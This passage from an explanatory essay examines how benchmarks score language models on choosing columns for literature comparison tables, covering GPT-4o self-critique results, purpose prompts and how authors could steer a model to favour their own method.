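The scores measure how closely a model's columns match the original authors' columns, not how impartial they are. A model would score lower for adding an important property that the authors had left out, and higher for reproducing their bias. More capable models may therefore score higher without choosing fairer columns.

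Asking a model to criticise its own columns didn't help much either. When Padmakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and then revise its columns, its score for matching the authors' columns went from 0.267 to 0.263. The score rose to 0.307 when GPT-4o could see the authors' columns while writing the criticism, so it could evidently act on a useful criticism but had trouble finding one by itself. Of 25 criticisms the researchers examined, about a quarter were too generic, a fifth contained small factual errors and another fifth contained mistakes in reasoning.

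Stating the table's purpose made a bigger difference. GPT-4o scored 0.18 when given only the papers' titles and abstracts, and 0.27 when Padmakumar and colleagues added a question that the table was meant to answer. They had no record of what the table's authors originally wanted, so they had GPT-4o infer the question from the finished table, its caption and the surrounding text. The question therefore steered the model towards the columns the authors had chosen.

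The requests in arXiv2Table have the same origin. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to mention the column names when writing the requests, and checked the results for leaks. Only 0.7% of the requests shared a word with the column headings. This stops a model from copying the headings, but a request can avoid every heading and still describe what the columns contain. One example request that GPT-4o received as a guide covers how each study conceptualises the problem, categorises the task, describes the data and summarises the findings, which is close to a list of four columns.

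This is sensible for a benchmark because it makes the task clear enough to score. It is a problem when authors use it to justify their own table. The Dogwood team could prompt a model to compare methods "for researchers who want causal evidence about large models but can't afford annotation". The model would probably return the three columns where Dogwood has ticks, and the team could truthfully say that a language model had chosen them.

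The purpose would be less biased if it came from someone with a task to do, and if the model were given only the earlier papers, not the one about Dogwood. Neither study did this. A simple experiment would be to generate columns this way for a set of published methods and count how often each new method still had the only full row.
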